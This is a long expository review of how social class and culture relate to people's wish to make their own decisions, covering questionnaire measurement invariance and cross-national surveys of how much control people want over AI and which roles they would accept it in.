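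Markus and Schwartz accept that working-class Americans get fewer and worse options. They also describe interviews with survivors of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Middle-class white survivors, who often had the means to leave, tended to describe their actions as choices. Working-class Black survivors, who often lacked the means, talked more about staying strong, caring for others and keeping their faith. The groups differed in race as well as class, so class may not fully explain the contrast. But someone who can't afford to leave has little reason to describe staying as a choice, whatever she thinks of choice in general.

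In the gift experiment, Stephens and colleagues asked participants how often they could decide how to do their tasks at work. Working-class participants had less say, and people with less say were more likely to take the offered pen. When the researchers adjusted for say at work, the link between class and taking the pen shrank by about a sixth, a reduction that could be due to chance. Experience at work might matter more than this suggests, since a single question is a crude measure of it.

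The way a study defines class affects which explanation it can test. A person's own education is a good guide to the jobs and options open to them now, while their parents' education is a better guide to how they grew up. Researchers could separate the effects of current options and upbringing by comparing graduates from working-class and middle-class families who now earn the same. If the graduates still differed, a learned value would be the more likely reason. The university students in these experiments come close to this comparison because they share a campus, but their families still differ in wealth. Na and colleagues found the same pattern when they sorted students by family income instead of mother's education.

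Na and colleagues kept both products in view throughout, and working-class students still followed the majority more, so low expectations about unseen options can't explain the result. Students for whom mistakes have worse consequences might follow the majority to be safe, but there was little risk here because the products differed only in style and nobody was spending money.

Na and colleagues tried to change the attitude itself in a third experiment. 101 American students wrote about what made them either similar to their family and friends or different from them, then chose products as before. Students of both classes followed the majority after writing about similarities, but neither class did so reliably after writing about differences. The writing didn't change anyone's income, so the students' finances can't explain the shift. Yet if a few paragraphs can have this effect, the attitude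 doesn't seem very deeply rooted. The experiment also can't show how much the writing reduced the class gap, because no group chose products without writing first.

### Replications in four countries

Most of these experiments were small, and much larger studies have since cast doubt on part of the theory. Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, tested 35 hypotheses about class with 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. A journal accepted their plan before they ran the study, so they had little room to pick the analyses that worked. Between 41% and 56% of the original effects reappeared, depending on the country.

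One of the hypotheses came from the 2007 research on choice. Stephens, Markus and Townsend had found in a sample of 801 Americans that people with more education reacted worse to becoming less distinctive, the idea behind the question about the car. Batruch and colleagues found that education made no difference in France and that the pattern was reversed elsewhere. The odds of a negative reaction were lower among the most educated people than among the least educated, by about 38% in the United States, 46% in Switzerland and 70% in India.

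There was also little other evidence that working-class people are more interdependent. People with less education described themselves as more interdependent only in India. In the United States and India, they reported receiving less support from other people. Batruch and colleagues conclude that people of higher class seem more oriented toward both themselves and others, and that psychologists need to reassess theories that contrast the two orientations.

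Hypotheses about constraint, uncertainty and status held up better. For example, people of lower class were more averse to financial risk in three of the four countries, as expected if they can't easily absorb a loss. This favours the simpler explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because Batruch and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with the gift, the confiscated pen or the majority's choices. Those results may still hold, but the size of the effects is much less certain than the original researchers thought in 2010 or 2016.

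Batruch and colleagues also measured sense of control, which is close to an internal locus of control. It correlated with class at .07 in the United States, .11 in France and .34 in Switzerland. In India the correlation was −.07, so people who placed themselves in a higher class felt slightly less in control. Constraint should lower people's sense of control, but this measure covers how much control people believe they have, not how much they want.

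Even if believing that one controls one's life affects the wish to decide for oneself, it probably can't explain much of the difference between classes in that wish. Among the Australian students who played the delegation game, those whose locus of control was one standard deviation more internal valued decision rights about 5 percentage points more. If the same were true of American adults, a correlation of .07 between class and locus of control would mean that people one standard deviation higher in class valued decision rights only about 0.4 points more for this reason. In Switzerland the figure would be about 1.7 points. Both are small next to the average premium of 31% that the students placed on deciding.

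### Class and decisions by AI

The gift experiment does not show that working-class people will readily let AI decide. They may have taken the pen out of regard for the experimenter, a reason that would not apply to software. If they instead took it because they expected little from the drawer, they might accept a machine's choice just as often. Researchers could test this by having a machine offer the pen to half the participants. For a larger decision, such as a loan, people with little money might be more reluctant to delegate than others, because a mistake would hurt them more.

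Surveys that compare income or education groups also have to account for familiarity with AI. Suppose that 60% of regular AI users and 20% of everyone else would let an AI agent book a trip, whatever their class. If 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates are regular users, 48% of graduates would do so, compared with 32% of non-graduates. This 16-point gap comes entirely from experience with AI. Comparing people with equal experience would remove it, but could also hide a real effect of class if some people don't use AI because they can't afford it.

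People with less power may also encounter AI mainly through decisions that someone else has automated. When an employer's software sets a warehouse worker's shifts, the employer has delegated a decision that was never the worker's to make. She might say in a survey that she doesn't want AI making decisions and mean only that she wants a say in her shifts. Or she might say that she is used to it, but that wouldn't mean she would let an agent choose her flat. To interpret either answer, researchers would need to ask who decided to use the AI and whether she could have refused.

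## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

A questionnaire can show which country's people want more control only if the same answer reflects an equally strong wish everywhere. Researchers can partly test this. Recent tests of questionnaires about locus of control and attitudes to AI mostly support comparing how traits relate to each other in different countries, but not comparing the countries' averages.

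### From a trait to an answer

Psychologists usually assume that a person's answer to a statement works like this:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, here the wish for control, and 0 means an ordinary amount of it. The intercept is the average answer of people with a trait of 0. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. Error covers everything else, such as a bad mood or a misread word, and averages out over many people.

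Imagine that people in two countries rate "I enjoy making my own decisions" from 1 to 5. Their average wish for control is 0 in both countries and the loading is 0.8 in both. But the intercept is 3.2 in one country and 3.7 in the other, perhaps because the translation sounds milder. The average answers are then:

3.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.2

3.7 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.7

The raw averages differ by half a point although the wish for control is the same. A real difference can be missed just as easily. If people in the first country had an average trait of 0.625, their average answer would also be 3.7.

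### Three levels of comparability

Measurement invariance means that a questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way in every group. It has three levels, which *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* describes for a relationship questionnaire used in Poland and the United States. Each level in the table adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
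|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements go with which trait | Whether the trait has the same parts |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things, such as delegating |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |

Multi-group factor analysis tests the levels in order:

1. Researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, but let each country have its own loadings and intercepts.
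2. They force the loadings to be equal and check how much worse the model fits people's actual answers.
3. They force the intercepts to be equal as well and check again.

A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers often treat a drop of more than .01 as a failure, though they usually check other measures too. This cut-off is a convention, and some studies use a different one. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), for example, allows a drop of up to .02 when testing loadings, so the same answers could pass or fail depending on the cut-off.

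The third step works because a real difference in the trait should affect all the statements, in proportion to their loadings. If people in one country score much higher on one statement but only slightly higher on another with the same loading, at least one intercept must differ between the countries. But anything that raises every answer by the same amount will usually look like a difference in the trait, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

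### "I'm my own boss"

In *The Internal–External Locus of Control Short Scale–4 (IE-4)*, Nießen, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) gave a four-statement questionnaire to 468 people in the United Kingdom and 474 in Germany. The two groups had similar mixes of age, gender and education. Two statements measure internal locus of control and two measure external.

| Statement | UK average (1–5) | German average (1–5) | Difference |
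|---|---|---|---|
| I'm my own boss (internal) | 3.20 | 4.14 | +0.94 |
| If I work hard, I will succeed (internal) | 3.60 | 3.91 | +0.31 |
| What I do is mainly determined by others (external) | 2.33 | 2.24 | −0.09 |
| Fate often gets in the way of my plans (external) | 2.60 | 2.80 | +0.20 |

The model with equal loadings fit well, with a CFI of .986. When the researchers also made the intercepts equal, the CFI fell to .793, a drop about 19 times the usual limit. The fit worsened because the gaps in the table are uneven. The model gives both internal statements the same loading, so a real difference in internal locus of control should have produced equal gaps, but one gap is three times the other.

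Translation probably explains part of this. Kovaleva, Beierlein and colleagues (2012) published the German original in *Eine Kurzskala zur Messung von Kontrollüberzeugung*. Its first statement is "Ich habe mein Leben selbst in der Hand", literally "I have my life in my own hands". A British nurse could believe that about her life and still answer truthfully that she is not her own boss. Two professional translators had translated the statements separately and then agreed on a version with psychologists and a translation expert, so even careful translation can change what a statement means.

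Nießen and colleagues treat the statement about hard work as the one that works differently across countries, and estimate that British people score almost a full point lower on internal locus of control. But there are only two statements, so the answers can't show which one works differently. If it is "I'm my own boss", the gap is only about 0.3 points.

Translation can cause problems within a country too. *Life satisfaction around the world* compared people who answered the same questionnaire in different languages within each of six countries, including Canada, India and the Philippines. It reports that scalar invariance between languages did not hold in any of the countries, although it nearly did in three. Translation may not be the only cause, because people who speak different languages may also differ in culture.

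### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. If a questionnaire has 15 statements in favour of control and 5 against it, and people in one country add half a point to every answer, they gain 7.5 points on the first 15 and lose 2.5 on the other 5, so their total rises by 5 points. The Desirability of Control Scale also has many more statements for control than against it, and 5 points on that scale would be about 0.4 standard deviations among the American students who first took it.

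Petrowski, Duhm and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)*, looked for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, in 2,522 Germans' answers to the four statements above. They compared two models. The first treats internal and external locus of control as separate traits. The second treats them as opposite ends of a single trait and assumes that people also differ in acquiescence. Both models fit equally well (CFI = .995). If the second is right, acquiescence accounts for about 11% to 16% of the variation in answers to each statement.

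Petrowski and colleagues prefer the second model because it is simpler in theory, but both models fit the answers equally well. Someone can also sincerely believe both that hard work brings success and that fate often interferes. In the study by Nießen and colleagues, people who scored higher on internal control tended to score slightly higher on external control in the UK (r = .12) but lower in Germany (r = −.29). British respondents may have been more inclined to agree with any statement, or they may have seen less conflict between effort and fate.

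Avoiding extreme answers can distort averages even more. The American students averaged about 5 per statement, one point above the midpoint of 4. People elsewhere who wanted control just as much, but marked answers half as far from the midpoint, would average about 4.5. Over 20 statements, their total would be about 10 points lower, or about 0.85 standard deviations.

People may also judge themselves against their compatriots. Suppose the average person's wish for control is 8 out of 10 in one country and 4 in another. If everyone compares themselves with the people around them, the average person in both countries will pick the middle of the scale, and the real difference won't show in their answers. This reference-group problem affects comparisons within a country less, because people there share a standard, though the young and the old may each compare themselves with people their own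 age.

Nießen and colleagues suggest that British and German people may have used different frames of reference. That is possible, but if respondents had compared their overall influence on their lives with that of their compatriots, their answers to both internal statements should have shifted by similar amounts. The gaps were uneven, which a change in the meaning of one statement explains better.

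### Remedies and their limits

Researchers can balance a questionnaire by writing as many statements against control as for it, so that the extra half point from acquiescence cancels out. But balance doesn't correct for people's tendency to avoid extreme answers. Someone who would otherwise mark 5 for a statement favouring control and 3 for one opposing it might mark 4.5 and 3.5. After the researcher reverses the second answer, both count as 4.5 instead of 5. Petrowski and colleagues also cite research in which reversed statements made short questionnaires less reliable.

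Anchoring vignettes address the reference-group problem. Everyone rates themselves and the same fictional person, such as Ana, who lets her brother book the flights but insists on choosing the hotel. If people in one country rate her wish for control at 3 and people in another rate it at 4, researchers can adjust for the difference when they compare people's ratings of themselves. This only works if everyone sees Ana in the same way and judges her by the standard they apply to themselves. Her insistence on the hotel may seem like a stronger wish for control in places where brothers usually plan family trips. The adjustment would then remove some of the cultural difference researchers want to study.

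In behavioural tasks, people make choices that require giving something up, rather than rating how much they agree with statements. In a delegation game that researchers ran in France and Japan, for instance, students could not appear to value a decision more just by agreeing with everything. But researchers still have to translate the instructions, and the same number of points may matter more to students in one country than in another. A game also covers only a narrow kind of decision, so it may not show how much people want to control the rest of their lives.

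Full scalar invariance is rare, so *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), which compares racial groups, recommends partial invariance, in which researchers let the intercepts of troublesome statements differ and use the other statements as anchors. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) describes this approach for a questionnaire about why people do small paid tasks online. The researchers had to let five intercepts differ between countries. They advise comparing the averages that the model estimates instead of the raw ones, and only if at least two statements per trait have equal intercepts. The British and German questionnaire has just two statements per trait, so both would need equal intercepts.

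Approximate invariance lets all the intercepts differ slightly between countries, which makes it attractive for surveys of dozens of countries. A related method, alignment, searches for a solution in which most intercepts are nearly equal and a few differ a lot. Both methods assume that differences are mostly small or rare. If people in one country add half a point to every answer, the methods may still treat that half point as part of the trait.

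### Control scales outside their original countries

Researchers in different countries have not agreed on what parts make up the desire for control. *The factorial structure of the Desirability of Control Scale among Kuwaiti subjects* (Abdullatif and Hamadah, 2005) found six factors, or groups of related statements, in the answers of 387 students. *Measuring the Desire for Control* (De Miguel Calvo, Martín Sanz and colleagues, 2013) found four factors in the answers of 1,999 people in Spain.

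| Sample | Factors |
|---|---|
| American students | General desire for control, decisiveness, preparing to prevent trouble, avoiding dependence, leadership |
| Kuwaiti students | General desire for control, decisiveness, attentiveness, avoiding dependence, leadership, regard for autonomy |
| Spanish general public | Forecast, autonomy, power and influence, reactance |

The Kuwaiti factors look much like the American ones, with an additional factor for regard for autonomy. Researchers have to judge how many factors to keep and what to call them, so the difference between five and six doesn't prove that the trait has an extra part in Kuwait. The Spanish sample also differed in age, with an average of 45. Each analysis used people from one country, so none tested whether a single model fits several countries. Until someone tests that with the full scale, a higher total in Kuwait than in Spain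 would not be good evidence that Kuwaitis want more control.

In the Spanish study, many people also chose answers at or near the top of the scale for five statements (a ceiling effect). If nearly everyone in two countries strongly agrees with a statement, their answers can't show which country's people feel more strongly. The alpha in the Spanish study was .74, a little lower than for the original scale.

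Comparing countries' average scores on the short locus of control questionnaire can mislead. Gedeon, El Zoghbi and colleagues (2026), in *The mediating role of self-esteem in the association between locus of control*, gave an Arabic version to 1,963 women in Lebanon, Egypt, Oman, Palestine and Morocco, who averaged 3.30 on internal control. In the study by Nießen and colleagues, British women averaged 3.43 and German women 4.06. The British and German averages are not comparable with each other, and the Arab women were younger and mostly university-educated, so these figures don't show that Arab women believe in their own influence about as much as British women do, or that German women believe in theirs much more strongly.

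The Arabic version was also unreliable, scoring .35 for internal control and .46 for external control, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Low reliability weakens observed correlations. If internal control had a true correlation of .30 with delegating, and researchers measured delegating perfectly, they would observe about .18 in the Arab sample and about .25 in the German sample, where reliability was .67. Someone comparing the raw correlations might wrongly conclude that believing in one's own influence matters less to Arab women.

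### Scales about AI

Questionnaires about AI show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. When the researchers treated the six answers as a single measure of support, metric invariance held but scalar invariance did not. Their finding that people who see more benefits in AI also support its military use is therefore more reliable than any ranking of countries by average support.

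Missing answers make the averages even harder to compare. Only 567 of the 1,000 French participants had a score for the full set of six questions, compared with 668 in Germany. If people without an opinion would have been more cautious, the French average of 4.97 out of 7 may overstate support more than the German average of 4.83 does.

In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, loadings were similar in Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples for all the questionnaires, but intercepts were not. The CFI fell by .023 to .061 when the researchers constrained the intercepts to be equal. This drop is much smaller than the one between Britain and Germany, but still large enough to make comparisons of averages doubtful.

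Many translations of AI questionnaires have been checked in only one country. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, tested a Japanese version of the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale with 3,689 people and dropped one statement that fit poorly. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that the Spanish version fit acceptably only after the researchers adjusted the model. Such changes can improve a questionnaire for use in one country while making it less like the versions used elsewhere. Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, tested the invariance of a Chinese questionnaire only between men and women and between students of different subjects, so their results can't show whether Chinese answers are comparable with German ones.

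Timing can also create false differences, because attitudes to AI may change quickly. *Conditional Values* (2026) covers 24 countries, with fieldwork that began in 2024 in 16 of them and in 2025 in the other eight. The researchers found almost no correlation between timing and favourable views of AI (−.08), but they note that they can't separate timing from country, and that their checks don't establish that the questions work the same way in every language.

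Many surveys ask only one question about whether AI should decide. Researchers then can't run the usual test, which checks whether a gap between countries is uneven across statements. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes a statistical model for such cases. Any such method needs extra assumptions or extra data, because a gap in one answer could come from the trait, the intercept or both. Adding a few questions about different decisions would be a simpler way to find out which.

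### Who takes part

A questionnaire that works equally well everywhere can still mislead if the people who answer it are unrepresentative. Psychologists have long relied on WEIRD samples, meaning people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Ge and colleagues cite a review by Linxen and others that found the same of most research at CHI, a major conference on human–computer interaction. Between 1990 and 2006, only 28 of 3,286 papers (less than 1%) at CHI and in four other prominent publications focused on culture. The share was still only 1.9% for 2010 and 2016–2020.

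Researchers often respond by adding a sample of students from one East Asian country. This is better than studying only Americans, but the main problems remain. China and the United States differ in wealth, schooling, politics and experience with AI as well as in models of the self, so comparing the two can't show which of these explains a difference in answers. To find out, researchers would need several countries that combine these characteristics in different ways, or direct measures of the characteristics in each person.

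Researchers can't assume that samples from different East Asian countries are interchangeable either. *Cross-Analysis of mHealth Social Acceptance Among Youth* compared young people's views of health apps in Japan and China and found signs that some questions had different loadings in the two countries. The evidence is mixed, because one measure of fit barely changed. *Analysis of classroom silence behaviors among Chinese and Korean undergraduates* reports different intercepts for the two groups. That result is also weak, because the model fit poorly (CFI = .69) even before the researchers constrained any parameters to be equal across the groups.

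Studying only students can also hide a difference between countries. Imagine that graduates in two countries both average 7 out of 10 on the wish to decide, while other adults average 6 in one country and 4 in the other. If 40% of adults in the first country and 20% in the second are graduates, the national averages are 6.4 and 4.6. A study of graduates would find no difference. With other numbers, it could exaggerate one.

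Adding samples also doesn't change the questions in the questionnaire. A scale written by American psychologists may cover giving orders and making one's own decisions, but leave out getting a powerful relative to help or persuading a group without seeming to. People who seek control in those ways would score low even with a perfect translation and a nationally representative sample. To find such gaps, researchers could ask people in several countries how they get their way, write statements based on the answers, and then test all the statements in every country, including the United States.

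## Control over AI in Chinese and American samples

Ge and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how much control people in different cultures want over AI, surveying European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. Control mattered to all three groups, though somewhat less to the Chinese respondents. All the respondents were imagining an ideal future AI, and none answered the same questions about a human delegate.

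The researchers reasoned that people treat AI as part of their surroundings. They therefore expected people with an independent model of the self to want control over AI, and people with an interdependent model to care less about control and more about connection.

### Seven pictures

In a pilot study, Ge and colleagues tested whether the groups differed as this theory requires. They showed 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people seven pictures of a person and the environment, with an arrow in each direction between them. The relative sizes of the arrows showed how much each influenced the other, ranging from the environment strongly influencing the person in picture 1 to the person strongly influencing the environment in picture 7. Participants chose the picture closest to their ideal.

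European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62. The gap of 0.85 between European Americans and Chinese participants is about 0.6 standard deviations. All three averages were close to 4, the middle picture, so no group wanted one side to dominate.

Ge and colleagues defined the environment to include other people and social norms as well as physical objects, so a participant who chose picture 2 may have been thinking of their parents rather than machines. The main study did not use the pictures, so it can't show whether people who wanted the environment to influence them also wanted less control over AI.

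### Control and connection

The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six future AI systems, which managed a home, looked after people's well-being, improved teamwork, helped people learn, protected endangered species or found errors on an assembly line. All six made decisions as well as predictions. Participants then gave two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how important it was for people to control what the AI does and one for how important it was to feel connected to it.

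| Average rating (1–5) | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

European Americans rated control 0.49 points higher than Chinese participants did, with a plausible range of 0.21 to 0.77. The gap is about half the overall standard deviation of 0.94. Differences between groups accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings. The overall average was 4.01, and the Chinese average was also well above the midpoint of 3. The groups differed much more on connection, where the gap was 1.20 points and differences between groups accounted for 17% of the variation.

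A gap of half a standard deviation between two groups does not reliably predict how any two people will differ. For example, the published averages and spreads would fit if 47% of European Americans and 20% of Chinese participants had given control a 5, with most of the others choosing 3 or 4. In a random pair with one person from each group, the European American would then give control the higher rating about half the time, the two would give the same rating about 28% of the time, and the Chinese participant would give the higher rating about 21% of the time.

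### Larger gaps in the forced choices

Participants also made nine choices between two descriptions of an ideal AI. The table shows how many chose the description that gave AI more capacity to influence people.

| Preferred description | Alternative | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | Has none | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Behaves differently across situations | Behaves consistently | 33% | 40% | 89% |
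| Has autonomy | Has little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Takes part in social situations | Works unobtrusively in the background | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| Keeps a personal connection with people | Remains an impersonal algorithm | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Gives care and also needs it | Gives care but needs none | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Has a tangible form, such as a body | Remains abstract | 28% | 34% | 66% |
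| Has spontaneity | Mainly does tasks humans have planned | 25% | 31% | 63% |
| Interacts on terms made by AI | Interacts on terms made by people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

In random pairs of one Chinese and one European American participant, only the Chinese participant would choose an AI with autonomy in about 55% of pairs, and only the European American would in about 7%. So the groups differ much more in these answers than in their control ratings.

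A forced choice can exaggerate a small difference by turning slight leanings into definite votes, but that can't explain a gap this large. Suppose two groups differ by half a standard deviation on a trait that follows a bell curve. The gap on a yes-or-no question is largest when the dividing line falls midway between the two averages, and even then only about 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. To get 76% and 28%, the groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations.

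The control ratings may understate the difference because the scale stops at 5. The two questions probably also measure different things, since a person can want an AI that acts on its own and still want the power to stop it. African Americans rated control almost as highly as European Americans did, yet they were much more likely to choose an AI with autonomy. Across all participants, the control rating correlated −.48 with the average of the nine choices, so people who cared more about control tended to prefer a less influential AI, though there were many exceptions.

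Several of the nine choices are about what kind of companion an AI should be. The largest gap was over feelings and the smallest was over who sets the terms, the choice closest to the question of who has the right to decide. Ge and colleagues estimated that the control rating accounted for only about an eighth of the difference between European American and Chinese participants on the nine choices, and the connection rating for about three-tenths, leaving more than half unexplained.

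The wording may have added to the gaps. An AI that "behaves differently across different situations" could be adaptable or erratic, and someone who read it as adaptable had little reason to prefer the alternative. Participants were also describing an ideal AI, so some may have chosen autonomy or spontaneity because it sounded more advanced, without meaning to give up authority.

### Who answered, and about what

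Ge and colleagues recruited both groups of Americans through an American online survey platform and the Chinese participants through a Chinese one. They excluded 59 of the 175 Chinese participants in the main study (34%) for failing attention checks, compared with 11% of European Americans and 15% of African Americans. The results were the same when they included everyone.

Some inattentive participants may still have passed the checks. Random answers average 3 on a five-point scale. If a fifth of the remaining Chinese participants answered at random, the attentive ones must have averaged 3.9 on control, and their gap with European Americans would be about 0.3 rather than 0.49. Inattention could therefore exaggerate the gap in control. It would have the opposite effect on the gap in autonomy, because random answers would pull the Chinese figure of 76% down toward 50%.

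The Chinese participants were also more often men than the European Americans (70% versus 46%) and younger (32 versus 40 on average). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which being male, younger and better educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role. When Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but not education, the gap in control ratings fell only slightly, to 0.44 points. People who were more familiar with AI rated control as more important, so wanting control doesn't seem to be just a fear of the unknown.

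A tendency among Chinese participants to avoid extreme answers doesn't explain the ratings well. It could lower their average for control, but it should also have kept their ratings of connection close to 3, and those were further from 3 than the European Americans' ratings. It is harder to rule out that the question about control sounds different in translation, because researchers can't test a single question for measurement invariance in the usual way.

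The question also asked about control by "people" rather than by the participant. Someone who thinks conservationists should control a wildlife AI might still let software book her holiday. With about 19 Chinese participants per scenario, the study was too small to show reliably whether the gap was the same for a home as for a factory. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they defined AI very broadly and did not check whether people's stated preferences match how they deal with actual AI.

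### AI as part of the self

*AI and culture* (Barnes, Zhang and Valenzuela, 2024), a review of research, suggests that individualists are more prone to see AI as external to the self and as a threat to their autonomy, uniqueness and privacy. Collectivists, who put more weight on the group, are more prone to see it as an extension of the self. People who like to decide might therefore still give control over AI a low rating. If a woman in Shanghai thinks of her AI agent as part of herself, she may feel that she chose the hotel it booked, and she would then have no reason to guard the decision from it.

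But 59% of the Chinese participants preferred an AI that needs care from people. Many of them seem to have had a companion in mind, since an extension of the self shouldn't need care the way a separate being would.

Experience of corruption may also influence attitudes to AI. *How reactions to AI are shaped by cultural differences*, a summary of the review by Valenzuela's business school, Esade, says that people in countries that have experienced a lot of corruption tend to trust algorithms that decide by fixed criteria. People who expect officials to want bribes may prefer a machine even if their model of the self is no different. To distinguish this preference from a weaker wish to decide, researchers would have to let people choose between an official, a machine and making the decision themselves.

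### Later studies

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, direct comparisons of what different cultures want from AI are still scarce. In one of the few, *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to make eleven choices each between two AI systems for medical treatment, bank loans or education. Each system came with four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy or fairness. From these choices the researchers worked out how much weight people gave each principle.

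Freedom and autonomy ranked ninth of the eleven principles. Offering it in place of solidarity, the lowest-ranked principle, raised the odds that people would choose a system by only about 5%, compared with 25% for privacy. Freedom and autonomy carried less weight in China than in the whole sample, which fits the result on control. But Chinese participants also gave less weight to privacy, avoiding harm, fairness, trust and responsibility. They may care less about such principles in general, or they may have chosen more haphazardly, which would make all the weights look smaller. Either way, the experiment doesn't show a difference specific to autonomy. The weight for freedom and autonomy was also not reliably above zero in Germany, so the results don't follow a simple East-West divide.

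The finding on connection has more support, at least in what people expect to like. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* describes two studies with 1,659 participants in which East Asians expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Westerners did. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports on people who talked to actual chatbots, some of them designed to seem more human. People in countries culturally more distant from the United States had a stronger wish for humanlike AI, but the humanlike design reduced Japanese participants' trust in the chatbot and their inclination to use it again. It had the opposite effect on Brazilians. People's stated preferences for an ideal AI may therefore be a poor predictor of how they respond to a real one.

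*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played games for money, some with another person and some with an AI. In one game, the first player could take a guaranteed 30 points for each player or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

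When an AI had taken this risk, 56% of second players in Japan shared the points with it, compared with 34% in the United States. The researchers focus on this result, but the first player's choice bears more directly on delegation, because the first player can let an AI decide about their money. Americans were about as willing as Japanese people to do this, with 78% of American and 79% of Japanese first players letting the AI decide. When the second player was human, 74% of Americans and 68% of Japanese people did so. First players stood to gain by handing over the decision, so their choices reflect trust more than the intrinsic value of deciding. Results from Japan also may not hold for China.

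For *The Delegation Contract*, Blackbox surveyed 1,050 consumers in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan about AI agents that act for their users. Of these consumers, 77% wanted a human to approve an agent's actions beforehand, and only one in ten was fully comfortable with an agent acting independently, including on financial decisions. Almost half wanted to approve every financial transaction themselves. The survey's sponsor, Sumsub, sells identity checks, so it has an interest in consumers' worries about agents. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people are happy to let AI act unsupervised.

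This finding could be consistent with the 76% of Chinese participants who preferred an AI with autonomy. People may like the idea of an autonomous AI in general but want to approve what it does with their own money. Blackbox also asked what people would do if an agent booked a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date. Only 14% said they would stop using it, 55% would limit it to tasks that don't involve money, and 31% would carry on as before.

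Blackbox did not survey Americans, so these figures can't show whether the gap in control extends to real agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* offers a better model for a comparison, because each respondent judged an agent's role in nine areas of life. If researchers gave those questions to similar people in China and the United States, and then let them set the permissions of an agent that spends their money, they could see whether the half-point gap found with imagined AI also appears with a real agent.

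## National surveys on letting AI decide

Chinese and American respondents differed by about half a point on a five-point scale when they rated how important it is for people to control AI. Larger surveys found that the share of people who would accept an AI doctor or teacher varies by about 50 percentage points across countries. Yet people in the same country differ from each other far more than countries do. Most of these surveys ask whether people would accept AI in some role. This doesn't show whether they would give up the right to decide.

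### Four roles in 35 countries

In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey of 30,994 internet users in 35 countries from July and August 2023, long before AI agents could book a whole trip. Respondents rated four statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers counted anyone who agreed, strongly or somewhat, as willing.

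| Role | Statement | Average | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Would use an AI companion "to support me in day-to-day tasks" | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Would use a service such as a chatbot "to talk through a minor mental health challenge" | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | "I would let my child be taught by an AI generated school teacher" | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
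| Doctor | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Many respondents probably took "companion" to mean an assistant rather than a friend, because the statement describes help with everyday tasks. Loneliness made almost no difference to their answers. The predicted share who would use the companion was only 0.2 points higher for people one standard deviation above the average on loneliness than for people one standard deviation below it. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood the word in different ways, which could have inflated the share who said they would use the companion.

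Wording may also explain why so many people accepted a mental-health adviser. People can talk through a minor problem with a chatbot without handing over any decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked how much of various activities people wanted to automate, and mental health and emotional support came last, averaging 1.51 on a five-point scale. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95. That sample was unusually well informed about AI, so the two surveys differ in more than wording.

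The statements about teachers and doctors are closer to delegation, but most parents already leave lessons to a teacher and most patients leave diagnosis to a doctor. Accepting AI in these roles would replace one delegate with another. A patient who wants to make every decision about her own treatment could still let an AI diagnose her.

### Trust in online information, and gender

Yankouskaya and colleagues also tested which characteristics predicted willingness, and trust in online information was the strongest predictor. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on trust, and men with women.

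| Role | Low trust | High trust | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 82.0% | 90.8% | 89.0% | 84.7% |
| Mental-health adviser | 56.7% | 76.8% | 71.3% | 63.6% |
| Teacher | 38.2% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 43.0% |
| Doctor | 30.4% | 54.5% | 49.3% | 34.8% |

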